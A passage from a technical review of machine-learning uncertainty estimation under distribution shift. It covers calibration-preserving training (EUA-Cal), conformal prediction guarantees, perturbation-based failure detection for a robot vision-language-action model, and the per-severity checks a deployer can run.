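The distance-aware models did considerably worse than dropout on the harder task of labelling every pixel under realistic shifts. They failed at ranking predictions by uncertainty, which matters at least as much as calibration for abstention, though Postels and colleagues call the failure poor calibration. The models were good at detecting inputs from unknown classes. They suit applications with time for only one run per input, but a user has to train them specially and choose how strictly to enforce the constraint.

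### Preserving the uncertainty of early training

Training can also make a network overconfident. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* that calibration was best early in training. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, ECE on validation images was lowest around epoch 60 of 200. After that, accuracy improved only slightly while ECE rose.

Their method, EUA-Cal, saves a frozen copy of the network at the point where validation ECE is lowest. It then trains the network with the loss

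L = L_CE + αL_EPR + βL_PSR

where L_CE is the usual classification loss. L_EPR penalises predictions that differ from those of the frozen copy. L_PSR penalises predictions that differ from a second set of probabilities, which depend on how close the frozen copy's features for an image lie to the average features of each class. The weights α and β are usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

On clean images, EUA-Cal lowered the ResNet-50's ECE from 3.4% to 0.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.2% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100. On the corrupted versions, it had a lower ECE than most of the other training methods at every severity. Xie and colleagues didn't include dropout or deep ensembles in the comparison.

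They also fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B on easy science questions (ARC-Easy) and tested it on three other question sets. The table gives the ECE in percent. IB-EDL is an existing method that trains the model to output a distribution over class probabilities.

| Test questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | IB-EDL | EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (familiar) | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Other science questions (SciQ) | 6.7 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
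| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 18.3 | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| Common-sense questions (CSQA) | 25.4 | 16.1 | 12.5 |

EUA-Cal halved the ECE on the common-sense questions, but it was still more than seven times as high as on familiar questions. On the harder science questions, EUA-Cal also lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 77.6%. As in the Bayesian-LoRA tests, the shifts left the text of the prompts intact. EUA-Cal requires no extra computation per prediction, but the user must be able to retrain the model.

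### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction chooses a threshold on any model's scores that comes with a statistical guarantee. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.05 on 95% of clean calibration images. A prediction set that includes every class with a probability of at least 0.05 will then contain the correct class about 95% of the time on new clean images. The exact rule adds a small correction for calibration set size.

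The guarantee holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or inaccurate, but it requires exchangeability, which roughly means that the test images come from the same source as the calibration images. If fog pushes the probability of the correct class below 0.05 on 30% of images, the sets will contain that class only 70% of the time.

Adding foggy images to the calibration set restores the coverage guarantee only on average, and only if the proportion of fog stays the same. If 10% of images are foggy, coverage could be 98% on clear images and 68% on foggy ones and still average 95%. A separate threshold for fog would fix this, but like ReCalX, it would require the system to recognise the condition.

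### Detecting failures in robots

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) shows how such a threshold works in practice on robots. Lee and Har monitored π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They made four copies of the model and added small random changes to some of the weights in each. The original model controlled the robot, and the uncertainty score was the spread between its planned movements and those of the copies.

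In simulation, the alarm threshold was the 49th smallest of 50 scores, each the highest from one successful run under familiar conditions. This guarantees that at most 5% of new successful runs under the same conditions will trigger a false alarm. The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the alarm catches, or how often it goes off falsely once the conditions change.

Tests of the alarm included 6,000 simulated runs with moved objects, changed surroundings or objects that looked different. They also included 50 runs with a black cup on a real robot arm trained to put a green cup in a box. In the table, ranking is the chance that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the alarm caught and the share of successes it did not flag. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

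| Method | Simulation, ranking | Simulation, balanced accuracy | Real arm, ranking | Real arm, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | 0.866 | 0.760 | 0.862 | 0.825 |
| Repeated sampling of movements | 0.814 | 0.712 | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| Separate novelty detector | 0.736 | 0.630 | 0.948 | 0.908 |

Altering the model's weights worked better than sampling several movements from the same model. Using more altered copies of the model added little, since the ranking score in simulation was already 0.852 with one. However, sampling raised the alarm earlier for the failures it caught, about 49% of the way through the run on average, compared with 56% for altered weights.

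The novelty detector is a small network trained on the model's features from successful runs to imitate a second, random network. Its error is larger on unfamiliar features, so the error measures novelty. It was the best method on the real arm, which was tested on only one task and one shift. In simulation, its ranking score ranged from 0.54 to 0.97 across shifts, probably because the robot often succeeded in scenes that looked unfamiliar. On all three shifts of one group of tasks, its balanced accuracy at the conformal threshold was 0.50 to 0.52, about the same as guessing.

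Lee and Har describe the weight method as training-free, but it needs careful tuning. The random changes worked best at a strength of 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm. On the real arm, a strength of 0.3 gave a ranking score of 0.40, which is worse than chance. Lee and Har chose the strength for the real arm using 20 successful and 10 failed runs, and failed runs can be expensive or dangerous to collect.

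### What a deployer can check

An overall error rate can hide a high error rate on perturbed inputs. If 5% of the inputs in the invented example are perturbed, the system's error rate when it acts is 4.0%, only slightly above the 3.0% on clean inputs. The 30% error rate on perturbed inputs becomes visible only if the deployer reports each severity separately.

Each kind of perturbation needs its own test. Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, tested ensembles and several forms of dropout on images cropped from traffic scenes with simulated rain, simulated fog or real snow. Heavy rain harmed classification more than localization, while heavy fog did the reverse. Dropout worked better in the feature-extraction layers for rain and in the last layers for fog. A car maker that tunes its uncertainty estimate for rain could therefore have the wrong settings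 for fog.

At each severity, the most useful figures are coverage and accuracy above the threshold the system will use. ECE is less direct because it also counts predictions the system would defer. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate above the threshold is below 3%, a deployer needs about 100 labelled examples of accepted predictions with no errors, and more if there are any errors. At high severity, there may not be that many accepted predictions, since the system should defer most of them.

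A separate detector for perturbed inputs can catch cases that confidence scores miss. Suppose a detector in the invented example flags 90% of perturbed inputs and 5% of clean ones, whether or not the prediction is right, and the system defers everything flagged. Errors on the 2,000 inputs fall from 204 to about 41, but the system also defers about 417 inputs it would have answered correctly. This is worthwhile if errors have serious consequences and perturbations are severe, but not if most of the flagged inputs are only slightly unusual.

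Lehmann and colleagues suggest building such detectors on the encoder's features instead of its confidence. This may not work well for the encoders that most need a detector, because their features barely changed under cloud. A detector that measures cloud, blur or noise directly in the pixels would not depend on those features, but it would identify only the kinds of damage its designers anticipated.
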